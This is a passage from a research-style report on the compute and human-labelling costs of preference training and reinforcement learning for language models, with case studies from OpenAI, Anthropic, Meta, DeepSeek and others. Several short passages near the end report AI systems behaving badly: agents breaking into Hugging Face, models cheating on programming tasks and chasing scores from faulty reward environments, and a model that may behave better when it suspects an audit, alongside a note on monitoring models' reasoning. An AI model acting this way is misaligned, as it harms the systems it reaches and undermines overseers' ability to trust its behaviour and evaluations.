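with only polynomial dependence on the other quantities. Earlier methods achieved $\sqrt T$, but with exponential factors in front. When $\beta$ is close to zero the new rate is also about $\sqrt T$, and halving the average shortfall takes four times as many labels. At $\beta=1$ it takes eight times as many. The proof covers only a problem with no prompts and a fixed list of answers, and the bound grows with the length of the list. For a language model, that list would contain every possible text.

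Li, Oh and Li (2025) prove in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that, with the usual KL penalty, a common bonus for optimism produces the same policies as no bonus. Training can increase the bonus by raising every score for a prompt equally, which changes neither the predicted preferences nor the policy. Their replacement bonus depends on how rarely the reference model writes an answer.

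### How few retrainings are enough

Several of these methods update the policy after every label, which would take a prohibitive amount of compute if each update meant a full retraining. Other theoretical work measures the number of policy changes, called the switching cost, separately from the amount of data. The motivation is often practical. *Logarithmic Switching Cost in Reinforcement Learning beyond Linear MDPs* (2023) cites limited computing resources, and *Multinomial Logit Bandit with Low Switching Cost* (2020) cites the time that crowdworkers take to answer. The latter studies feedback given as choices among several options, using a model whose two-option case is the Bradley-Terry formula.

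Far fewer updates can give nearly the same regret. According to *A Nearly Optimal and Low-Switching Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), in problems where rewards depend linearly on $d$ features, about $d\log K$ updates are enough for $K$ attempts, and a lower bound nearly matches this. One such method updates only when a measure of the information in the data has doubled. For some smaller problems, *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost* (2022) reduces the growth in updates to $\log\log T$. With a million attempts, $\log T$ is about 14 and $\log\log T$ is less than 3, though these figures leave out constant factors.

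Suppose a developer follows a simple version of the doubling rule, retraining the reward model from scratch at 1,000 labels, 2,000, 4,000 and so on up to 256,000. The nine training runs would process 511,000 labels in total, counting reused labels each time, which is about twice the final dataset. If each of the nine rounds instead added the same number of new labels to reach 256,000, the total would be 1.28 million.

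Another approach, also studied under the name deployment efficiency, fixes the number of policy changes in advance. *A Benchmark for Low-Switching-Cost Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a method limited to ten deployed policies, and treats learning from a fixed dataset as the case with no changes. Most of this work assumes numerical rewards and problems much simpler than language. The closest equivalent for preference labels is Ye and colleagues' theorem, which involves few rounds and very large batches.

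### A factor-of-two limit on AI labels

Labels from an AI judge are cheap but may be systematically wrong. A developer can use a small number of true labels to estimate and remove this bias. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that, if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, even unlimited AI labels can at most halve the number of true labels needed. The theorem applies to unbiased estimates of a model's average score when each answer is marked pass or fail. It assumes random sampling and a judge that is right at least half the time.

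The correlation $\rho$ between the judge's verdicts and the true ones limits how much AI labels can reduce the need for true labels. With unlimited AI labels, the best unbiased estimate has $(1-\rho^2)$ times the variance of an estimate from true labels alone, so it is as precise as one from $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as many true labels. Suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time and the judge's verdicts are also 90% accurate. At best, the judge catches every failure but wrongly flags an equal number of good answers. Then $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and 1,000 true labels combined with the AI labels give the same precision as 1,800 true labels alone. As both accuracies approach 100%, $\rho^2$ in this best case approaches one half, and the reduction in true labels needed approaches a factor of two.

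On the knowledge test MMLU and the chat test MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that using a model as a judge reduced the number of labels needed by less than a factor of two in almost every case, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates can reduce the number by up to a factor of four, so the limit matters less where checking an answer is easier than producing one.

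Training doesn't have to be unbiased, which leaves room for larger savings. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, analyse the gradient, the direction in which training changes the model's parameters. If the estimate has to be unbiased, $n$ human labels leave a variance of about $S/n$ however many AI labels the developer adds, except when the two kinds of label give perfectly correlated gradients. Here $S$ is the part of the human-label variance that the AI labels can't explain. Allowing some bias reduces the best possible squared error to

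$$\frac{1}{n/S+1/B^2}$$

where $B$ is the size of the bias from training on AI labels alone. If $B^2$ equals $S/n$, the error is half the unbiased minimum. If the bias is much smaller, AI labels can do most of the work, and if it is much larger, the advantage disappears. The developer doesn't know $B$ and has to estimate it during training.

### What the bounds leave out

None of these results accounts for the cost of compute. In *A Tutorial*, a survey of learning from fixed datasets, Che (2025) explicitly leaves out computational complexity, reasoning that there is no point in working out the compute for a task that needs an impractical amount of data. But a method can need few labels and still be too expensive to run. If a developer followed XPO literally for 25,000 labels and retrained from scratch after each one, the policy would process 12,500 times as much data as in a single pass.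 Xie and colleagues' guarantee also allows larger batches, but it doesn't show which batch size is cheapest.

The bounds also leave out answer length, the time spent waiting for labellers and the choice between more prompts and more rollouts per prompt. Most assume that every judge applies the same fixed preferences. The bounds describe worst cases, so a real project may need far fewer labels than they suggest.

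Even when theory clearly favours one method, prices can make another the better choice. In the earlier five-round example, a method that needed 10% fewer than the original 250,000 labels would save $25,000 at $1 a label. With 1,000-token rollouts, that saving would be three times the original compute cost, so the method would be worth using even if it doubled the compute. With 32,000-token rollouts, the saving would be only about 6% of the original compute cost, so doubling the compute would cost far more than the method saved.

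## Developers' accounts of preference training in rounds

Between 2017 and 2024, several developers described how they had run this cycle and gave actual figures for the number of labels, the number of rounds and the size of the models. The first account concerns games and simulated robots. The rest describe chat models, whose labels mix judgements of conduct and skill.

### Games and simulated robots

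The experiments that launched RLHF needed few labels, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Contractors took three to five seconds to choose the better of two clips, each one or two seconds long. With 700 comparisons per task, agents on eight simulated robotics tasks performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons per game. Some agents matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning, but the agent playing Qbert never got past the first level.

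An Atari agent trained for 50 million steps, and people compared clips covering at most 275,000 of them, or about half a percent. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no obvious reward formula, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their time.

Labelling ran alongside training rather than in separate rounds, and neither network restarted from scratch. People gave labels more often early in training than later. For Atari, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, which gave new labels more weight and kept the computation per pass from growing.

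Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 in compute and $36 in labelling at the US minimum wage, and concluded that further savings on labels would soon bring diminishing returns. Each label cost less than a cent because judgments took seconds instead of minutes.

They also tested gathering all the labels at the start, using simulated labels, and the agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same volley indefinitely. This is direct evidence for collecting labels during training, but it may apply less to language models. The early labels judged the behaviour of untrained agents, whereas a language model already writes passable answers before its first round.

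### InstructGPT

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked answers. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, they ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Four answers make 6 pairs and nine make 36, so the rankings contained between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus any ties. Ranking also saved compute, because the reward model needed only nine forward passes for nine answers, whereas processing the 36 pairs separately would have taken 72. But pairs from the same ranking contain much of the same information, so they are less informative than the same number of independent labels.

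OpenAI's procedure for training InstructGPT could be repeated in rounds, but most of the comparisons were between answers from supervised models, and only some used answers from models already trained with PPO. The training was therefore closer to one round than to several.

OpenAI used one reward model with 6 billion parameters for all three policies, and the critics were the same size. It found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, and using one would have required much more compute. By the formulas given earlier, PPO on the largest policy takes about $10.3N$ FLOP per rollout token, compared with $20N$ if the reward model and critic are both as large as the policy.

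OpenAI measured compute in petaflop/s-days, each of which is $8.64\times10^{19}$ FLOP. For the largest model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, while pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640. Together, the two alignment stages used 1.8% as much compute as pretraining. The 60 petaflop/s-days of reinforcement learning equal $5.2\times10^{21}$ FLOP, slightly more than the five-round example with short answers, and would take about 3,600 H100-hours at the speed assumed there.

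Much of that compute was probably used to preserve the model's existing skills. PPO alone had lowered its scores on reading comprehension and translation, so OpenAI mixed pretraining text into the updates, using eight pretraining examples for each of 256,000 rollouts. If every example filled the model's context of about 2,000 tokens, training on them took $4.4\times10^{21}$ FLOP, or 85% of the reinforcement learning total. Everything else, including supervised fine-tuning, would then come to about 0.4% of GPT-3's pretraining compute.

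Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI concluded that, for its customers' requests, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training a larger model. The comparison measured how well the models followed instructions, which GPT-3 had never been trained to do, so it doesn't show that the small model knew as much. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the small InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

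### Anthropic's weekly models

Anthropic made repeated updates part of its method. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes models of up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers supplied the labels by chatting with a model and choosing between two answers at each turn. Some asked for help and chose the more helpful answer, while others did red-teaming, trying to provoke harmful behaviour and choosing the more harmful answer.

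The labels came in three stages:

- The first had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 from red-teaming, all on a model that had not yet had any preference training.
- The second had 52,000 and 2,000. Here the model usually wrote 16 candidates and a reward model picked the best, a method called rejection sampling.
- The third had 22,000 helpfulness comparisons, collected over about five weeks from models that Anthropic updated roughly once a week. That is around 4,400 labels per update.

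In the second stage, workers reported that the rejection-sampling models responded more slowly. Anthropic raised the workers' pay to compensate, which made labels more expensive.

For each weekly update, Anthropic added the new labels to the old ones, trained new reward models on the mixture, and trained new policies rather than continuing to train the previous ones. It had workers use several versions at once, which kept the answers varied and let the team compare versions without a separate evaluation. The weekly labels did not cover harmlessness, and Anthropic later used AI feedback for that in Constitutional AI.

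Comparisons became harder as the models improved. The final reward model predicted 74% of held-out choices from the first stage, 70% from the second and 67% from the third.

Workers clearly preferred the weekly models to earlier ones, but the weekly models had about 20% more training data and better settings. To control for these differences, Bai and colleagues trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with the same settings and about 44,000 helpfulness labels each. One set of labels came entirely from the first stage, and the other had about 15,000 from each stage. Workers preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

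This is good evidence that labels on a better model's answers are more useful for training, as the theory of coverage predicts. It doesn't show that a fixed labelling budget produces a better model when spread over several rounds. The two policies had equal amounts of training data, but their total labelling budgets differed because the models that wrote the later answers had already been trained on as many as 140,000 earlier labels. Bai and colleagues also suspect that the workers got better at the job as the project went on.

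### Llama 2's five versions

Meta released the most detailed label counts. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) lists 14 weekly batches of comparisons covering both helpfulness and safety. Together they contain 1,418,091 labels, with 5,561 in the first batch, 84,388 in the seventh and 249,356 in the last. The batches grew because Meta added annotators and they worked faster with practice. Meta collected 45% of the labels in the last three weeks.

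Later labels took more reading, because the average length of an answer with its preceding conversation rose from 547 tokens to 1,008. As the models improved, annotators also said much more often that two answers were about equally good. In those cases the helpfulness reward model predicted the annotator's choice only 55% of the time, barely better than chance, against 81% when the annotator had rated one answer significantly better. Even so, accuracy was still rising with more data when collection ended.

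Meta had planned to rely more on written demonstrations. It stopped collecting them at 27,540 after finding that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the annotators' own, and shifted its effort to comparisons.

As labels accumulated, Meta trained better reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It used them to produce five successive versions of the chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, in sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each version started again from the base model. For the first four, Meta used only rejection sampling, fine-tuning the model on the sampled answers that the reward models scored highest. For the fifth, it added PPO afterwards. Meta sampled answers only from the 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller models on the highest-scoring ones, so it did not have to sample separately for each size.

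Restarting from the base model meant that a version could lose abilities earlier versions had. V3, trained only on answers from V2, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Meta then included the best answers from all previous versions, which Touvron and colleagues say fixed the problem, though they give no figures. Keeping old answers requires only storage and some extra training.

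The label counts also allow an estimate of the compute needed to retrain reward models. One pass over all of Meta's own labels with a 70-billion-parameter reward model takes about $9.5\times10^{20}$ FLOP, or 0.1% of the $8.4\times10^{23}$ needed to pretrain the policy on 2 trillion tokens. Retraining from scratch every week for 14 weeks, each time on all the labels collected so far, would take about 0.5% of the pretraining compute. This weekly retraining would process 4.7 times as many labels as a single pass, compared with 7.5 times if the weekly batches had been equal, because most labels arrived late. A second reward model and the public datasets that Meta mixed in would add to these figures.

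PPO was also quick. A run on the 70-billion-parameter model lasted 18 to 37 hours (200 to 400 steps of about 330 seconds each). Pretraining that model took 1.72 million GPU-hours, so even the longest PPO run used less than 1% as many, unless it occupied more than about 470 GPUs. Meta had split the parameters across its chips in a way that suited training but made generation about 20 times slower. Runs would have taken far longer if it had not gathered a full copy of the parameters on each server before generating.

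### Llama 3 and Nemotron-4

For Llama 3, whose models have up to 405 billion parameters, Meta kept the basic routine but replaced PPO with DPO. Each of the six rounds consisted of rejection sampling, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, reports that Meta also tried PPO but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better.

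Rejection sampling still required many new answers, usually between 10 and 30 per prompt according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. These generally came from Meta's best model of the previous round, or from whichever model was best at a particular skill. If the reward model is as large as the policy, writing and scoring an answer takes $4N$ FLOP per token. Obtaining each token of a winning answer therefore takes $40N$ to $120N$ FLOP, while training on it takes only $6N$. This makes generation speed important, and Meta more than doubled it during rejection sampling by using PagedAttention, which wastes less memory when managing the KV cache.

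Nvidia went further in replacing people, using mostly synthetic data to align Nemotron-4 340B. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes two rounds of data generation. In the first, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model from the French company Mistral, generated data that Nvidia used to train an intermediate checkpoint of its own base model. The resulting model outperformed Mixtral and generated better data for the second round. Nvidia used that data to train a later checkpoint.

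Starting with a smaller model also saved compute. Mixtral uses about 13 billion parameters per token, so by the $2N$ rule each token from the second generator took about 26 times as much compute as a token from Mixtral. Nvidia's use of intermediate checkpoints suggests that it began alignment before it had finished pretraining, which would have saved calendar time.

### Small compute bills and long waits

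The table sets out the six pipelines. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Pipeline | Policy size | Rounds | Preference labels | Reused | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games and robots, 2017 | Small networks | Continuous | 700 per robot task; 5,500 per game | Policy and reward model | Nothing from scratch |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 1.3, 6, 175 | Mostly one | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | One reward model for all sizes | A policy of each size |
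| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | Up to 52 | Two stages, then weekly updates for five weeks | 86,000; 54,000; then about 4,400 a week | All labels | Reward models and policies |
| Llama 2, 2023 | 7 to 70 | Five versions | 14 weekly batches, from 5,561 to 249,356 | Labels; after V3, the best answers from every version | Reward models; policy from the base model |
| Llama 3, 2024 | Up to 405 | Six | Count not published | Best earlier models, to write answers | Policy, by fine-tuning and DPO |
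| Nemotron-4 340B, 2024 | 340 | Two of data generation | Mostly synthetic data | Previous aligned model, to write data | A newer base checkpoint |

For the language models with usable figures, alignment took little compute compared with pretraining. OpenAI's figure of 1.8% of GPT-3's pretraining compute covers only the final runs. Lambert's multiplier of 10 for working out the recipe would raise it to 18%, and his upper figure of 100 would raise it to 180%. The upper figure can't apply to InstructGPT, because OpenAI wrote that labelling and training, including experiments, cost only a fraction of what GPT-3 did.

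The share was also small because answers were short at the time, averaging 234 tokens in Meta's Llama 2 comparisons. Later pipelines built on verifiable rewards use a much larger share of their compute after pretraining.

Labelling took much longer than the training runs. Meta needed 14 weeks to collect its comparisons for Llama 2, but the longest PPO run on its largest model took about a day and a half. More GPUs would have shortened that run but would not have sped up the labelling. The need to recruit and train annotators limited the early batches. Anthropic's weekly updates also depended on a steady supply of new conversations.

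Safety testing added to the wait. Meta had more than 350 people red-team Llama 2 and repeated the exercise over several months as new versions appeared. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of prompts that drew a violating answer fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour. Meta held back the 34-billion-parameter model because there had not been time to red-team it sufficiently. Synthetic data, as used for Nemotron-4, avoids much of the wait for labels, but models trained on it still need safety testing.

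### Comparisons the developers didn't make

None of these developers retrained the same large model with fewer rounds, so their accounts can't show how much each round added. Llama 2 overtook ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after V3, according to Meta's own reward models. But the number of labels, the difficulty of the prompts, the reward models and the annotators' experience all changed between versions, and the last version also added PPO. Meta might have got most of the improvement, or very little of it, from one large round of 1.4 million labels.

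InstructGPT shows that nearly a single round of preference training can bring a large gain over a pretrained model. The 2017 test and Anthropic's comparison of equal-sized datasets suggest that fresh labels help, but neither shows how many rounds are best for a fixed budget. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two rounds with agents that built towers on request, adding new labels to the old, but still lists the best way to alternate between collecting data and training as an open question.

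Developers also tend to leave out failed attempts when they publish their training recipes, which makes repeated training look cheaper and more dependable than it is. *Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, is unusual in describing two failures. One was rejection sampling, which Meta had used in every round of Llama 3. The team found that it improved results too little to justify the compute. They suspected that the judge model was the problem, because publicly available models often struggled to pick the best candidate answer.

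They also tried online DPO. After 200,000 rollouts on mathematics problems, scores had barely changed on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and had fallen on the harder MATH benchmark. Both failures involve methods that generate fresh answers for a model to judge, and suggest that another round may be wasted if the judge can't tell which new answers are better.

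## Developers' accounts of large-scale reinforcement learning

The preference training that OpenAI described for InstructGPT and Meta described for Llama 2 used at most one or two percent as much compute as pretraining. Reinforcement learning takes a larger share for reasoning models, because developers train them mostly with verifiable rewards, on huge numbers of long rollouts. Most of the compute figures below come from this kind of training, which aims mainly to improve skill. It also includes some training for conduct, but developers don't state how much.

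### DeepSeek and Olmo 3

According to DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model (2024), the final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for sale in China. Pretraining used 2.664 million of those hours, extending the model to longer texts used 119,000, and post-training used 5,000. At the rental price of $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed, the whole run cost $5.576 million, of which post-training cost $10,000, or 0.2% of the total.

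A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on the same base. In the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in 2025, the company reported that training took 147,000 H800-hours and cost $294,000. That is about 29 times the hours used for V3's post-training, and 5.5% of those used for its pretraining. Only 41,000 of the hours went on R1 itself. DeepSeek spent the rest on preparation, using 5,000 hours to produce fine-tuning data and 101,000, more than two-thirds of the total, to train R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. Lambert (2026) explains in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that DeepSeek used R1-Zero to seed reasoning behaviour for the full run.

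DeepSeek reported that post-training for V3.2, released in December 2025, cost more than 10% as much as pretraining. For V3, a year earlier, the figure was 0.2%. If the pretraining cost for V3.2 refers to V3's 2.664 million GPU hours, post-training took over 266,000 GPU hours and cost more than $530,000.

The Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 H100s, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Post-training took about nine of those days. It probably used a smaller share of the compute than of the time, since the institute's later extension of the reinforcement learning run used only 224 GPUs. That extension cost about $226,000 at the same hourly price, adding 8% to the original cost.

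### The shift at OpenAI and Anthropic

The largest developers don't publish breakdowns like DeepSeek's, so the evidence about them comes mostly from outside estimates. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks computing trends in AI. According to its *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used around 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training until about September 2024. With the methods behind reasoning models, which came next, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and it was very cheap because post-training was only about 1% of the bill.

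Epoch AI illustrates the saving with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. If the model had cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, the new methods would have matched its performance with only $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. This tenfold reduction in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark. But it helps explain why OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, by doing much more post-training on a smaller model.

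Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that starts at 1% of a fixed pretraining budget would match it in eight months. Each further tripling would then at least double total compute, so Epoch AI expected in September 2025 that this growth could not last much more than another year.

SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and data centres, estimated how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their combined compute. In the chart that Lambert shows, the share used for post-training and reinforcement learning rises from 5% in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in the last quarter of 2026, while the share used for pretraining falls from 67% to 7%.

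These figures are an analyst's estimates, and those for the later quarters are projections. Lambert took them from a news site, OfficeChai, rather than directly from SemiAnalysis. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis in January, described the laboratories as "laser focused on scaling compute for RL". This supports the direction of the estimate but not its numbers.

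Spending on pretraining can grow even as its share of the total falls. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. At threefold to fourfold a year, total spending would grow 20-fold to 45-fold from early 2024 to late 2026. If spending follows the SemiAnalysis shares, pretraining grew twofold to fivefold over that period, and post-training grew 200-fold to 500-fold.

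Anthropic has since published some evidence of what post-training adds. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan (2026), gives the company's pretraining losses, which measure how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities.

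OpenAI's models show the same pattern more strongly. GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and o3 had losses within 0.002 of each other but scored 127, 142.5 and 149, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than o3 but scored only 137. The reasoning models' gains must have come from something after pretraining. It is harder to tell how much came from extra compute, because the methods and training problems also improved.

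### One model's run and the laboratory's total

Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train. That was lower than many outsiders had assumed. The figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post that relays a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish.

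Anthropic's statement that most Claude models in 2026 were trained with less than $10^{26}$ FLOP allows for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov points out that it is consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, using more than that, and guesses that Opus 5.5 did too. Other laboratories may also use more compute. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish as saying that Anthropic doesn't know its competitors' figures but believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

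A training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP would take about 69 million H100-hours at $4\times10^{14}$ FLOP per second per GPU, and would cost $190 million at the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 per hour. You's estimate of Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure is almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. Even if half of that went on serving customers, the rest would pay for about 26 such runs.

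Part of the gap comes from measuring compute in FLOP. A run made up largely of long rollouts spends much of its time generating text, and chips run far below their peak speed during generation. At a quarter of the average speed assumed above, the same $10^{26}$ FLOP would cost $760 million.

Experiments probably account for much more. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's spending on research compute, including both experiments and final runs, at about $5 billion for 2024 and $9 billion for 2025. The $200 million in the GPT-4.5 illustration is small compared with those totals. According to 机器之心, Kaplan makes the same point about Anthropic, saying that compute is perhaps still the most important resource in AI research because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it, even though the number of FLOP in one run no longer indicates how capable the model is.

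AI that helps with research may add to the experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how research progresses:

$$\text{progress}\propto(\text{labour})^{0.55}\times(\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

Labour here includes work done by AI. Doubling both labour and compute doubles the speed of progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%, because there is no extra compute to test the additional ideas. A laboratory whose models start doing research therefore has a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments, even if its final training runs stay the same size. The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli argues that his main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact formula.

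The total compute also includes discarded runs and runs for unreleased models. The Allen Institute used about 37,000 GPU-hours to try four learning rates for fine-tuning Olmo 3 Think, and kept the result of 9,000 of those hours. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan's charts include three internal models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released.

What counts as a single run is also partly a matter of definition. Epoch AI asks whether a smaller model's training compute should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote its training data. McCandlish's clarification, as backslashN relays it, doesn't settle this for Claude. The same question arises with DeepSeek's accounts. Counting only R1's own 41,000 hours would leave out the 101,000 for R1-Zero, without which DeepSeek would have had to start R1's training differently.

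### Where the compute goes

Rollouts have become much longer in both time and tokens. Microsoft AI, the division that trains Microsoft's own models, measured a million rollouts from one day of a production run, and Lambert reproduces the medians. A turn here is one stretch of the model's writing, after which it may run a command or open a web page and read the result.

| Type of task | Median duration | Turns |
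|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Questions about images | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive coding | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

A competitive coding rollout lasts 34 minutes. The model uses no tools, so it spends that time generating text. A software engineering rollout averages about 22 seconds per turn, including some time waiting for commands and tests to finish. During the wait, the model's KV cache either takes up memory on the chip or has to be moved elsewhere. Lambert thinks the longest tasks probably use millions of tokens per rollout. He adds that Microsoft AI isn't at the frontier, so the leading laboratories may well run longer rollouts.

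These durations also limit how often developers can update the policy. A developer that waited for every software engineering rollout in a batch to finish before each update could make at most about 15 updates a day, and fewer in practice because half the rollouts take longer than the median. Instruction following would allow up to 720. Developers can avoid the wait by updating the policy while rollouts are still running, but then some of the training data come from an older version of the policy.

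Each token takes more computation as the context grows. In a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, attention takes 30% as much computation as everything else at 32,000 tokens, but more than nine times as much at a million. The KV cache for a single million-token rollout would fill about 328 gigabytes, more than the memory of four H100s. Newer models use less computation for attention and have smaller caches, and an agent can summarize or drop old material, so these figures are an upper limit on the computation and memory a long rollout needs.

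Many tasks have no answer that a program can check, and Lambert notes that developers rely heavily on language models to grade these. A grader as large as the policy uses $2N$ FLOP for each token it reads, adding 25% to the $8N$ used by the leanest form of GRPO. A grader that reasons at length before giving a score needs more compute, because it must also generate text, which it does as slowly as the policy.

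Monitoring is a newer expense. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. According to Lambert, OpenAI afterwards put the overhead of monitoring its models' reasoning at about 20% of the inference compute being monitored. In reinforcement learning, inference means generating the rollouts, which takes $2N$ of the $8N$ FLOP per token in the leanest form of GRPO. Monitoring all of it would therefore add $0.4N$, or 5%. In the earlier example with 32,000-token rollouts, generation took almost half of the GPU time, so the same overhead would add nearly 10% to the bill.

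### Training specialists and combining them

Until 2025, developers usually took one model through all the training stages in sequence. In 2026, several switched to a recipe that Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, introduced with its MiMo-V2-Flash model. According to Lambert, the developer first fine-tunes one model as a common starting point, then trains several copies of it into specialists, each in one domain and with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Finally, the developer combines the specialists by on-policy distillation, using them as teachers for a single student model.

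DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra also use this recipe, and Lambert says the latest GPT models do too. DeepSeek had moved towards it with V3.2. It trained specialist models in areas such as mathematics and agentic coding, then used them to generate training data for the final model.

Xiaomi reported that in the last stage, the student matched the teachers' best performance using less than a fiftieth of the compute of ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The saving applies only to the student, because the developer still has to put each teacher through its own full post-training.

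Rounds are hard to count under this recipe. Suppose a developer trains eight specialists for three rounds each, then combines them in one more round by training a student model whose answers the specialists judge. The developer has generated answers, judged them and retrained a model 25 times, but if the specialists train in parallel, the process takes only as long as four rounds. Counts of 4 and 25 are equally defensible, and neither is comparable with the six rounds that Meta reported for Llama 3.

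If each specialist practises only in its own domain, the eight together generate about as many rollouts as one model practising in all eight. Combining them in the final stage takes extra compute, but the developer can then repair one domain separately. Suppose a round for one specialist takes one unit of compute and combining all eight takes two. Another round for the coding specialist, followed by a new student, then takes three units. A single model might need to practise in every domain again to avoid forgetting the others, which would take eight. The advantage disappears if most of the specialists need another round, because the developer also has to repeat the combining stage.

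### How much of the spending is alignment

None of these developers has published what share of this compute goes to alignment in the narrow sense of training the model to behave well rather than making it more skilled. They may not be able to calculate it. Kaplan describes a single reinforcement learning stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless. For V3.2, DeepSeek merged reasoning, agent tasks and what it calls human alignment into one stage, because training on them one after another risked making the model forget what it had already learned. The 10% it reports covers all three.

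Ordinary preference training appears to be a small part of the total, by rough arithmetic. The earlier five-round example, with a 70-billion-parameter policy and 1,000-token answers, took $4\times10^{21}$ FLOP, or 0.004% of $10^{26}$. With 32,000-token rollouts it took 0.14%, and a policy ten times as large would raise that to 1.4%. Microsoft AI's median rollout durations also suggest this. Instruction following is the category on its list closest to training for conduct. If a run contained equal numbers of instruction-following and software engineering rollouts at the median durations, instruction following would take 2% of their combined time.

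Training models to behave well may come to require more compute. A model may cheat on a programming task only after an hour of failed attempts, and a developer who wants to train out the cheating would first have to run the model through that hour of work.

Training for skill can also create alignment problems that then have to be fixed. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, each a set of tasks with a way of scoring them. Kaplan warns that heavy optimization against even one badly designed reward can amplify misbehaviour and teach a model to chase scores. 机器之心 reports his view that some recent alignment incidents are connected with faulty environments. Checking and repairing environments serves both skill training and alignment, so the cost could reasonably be counted under either.

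Some of the spending on pretraining may also help with alignment. Kaplan published scores from an automated audit of four Claude models that went through post-training at the same time, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. The scores, from the smallest model to the largest, were 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67. He attributes the trend to stronger pretrained models generalizing better from their alignment training. If so, a laboratory could get better behaviour from the same feedback by first paying for a stronger base model. He calls the evidence preliminary. The largest model, Fable 5.2, also showed the most awareness that it might be under test, so it may have behaved better because it suspected an audit.

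## What human feedback costs to buy

Human feedback, unlike H100 rental, has no public price list. Laboratories buy most of it under private contracts from companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which recruit and manage the workers. The evidence on prices consists of a few contract sizes, advertised pay rates, interviews with buyers and sellers, and outside estimates. Preference labels train both conduct and skill, whereas expert tasks and training environments mostly train skill.

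### Prices on record

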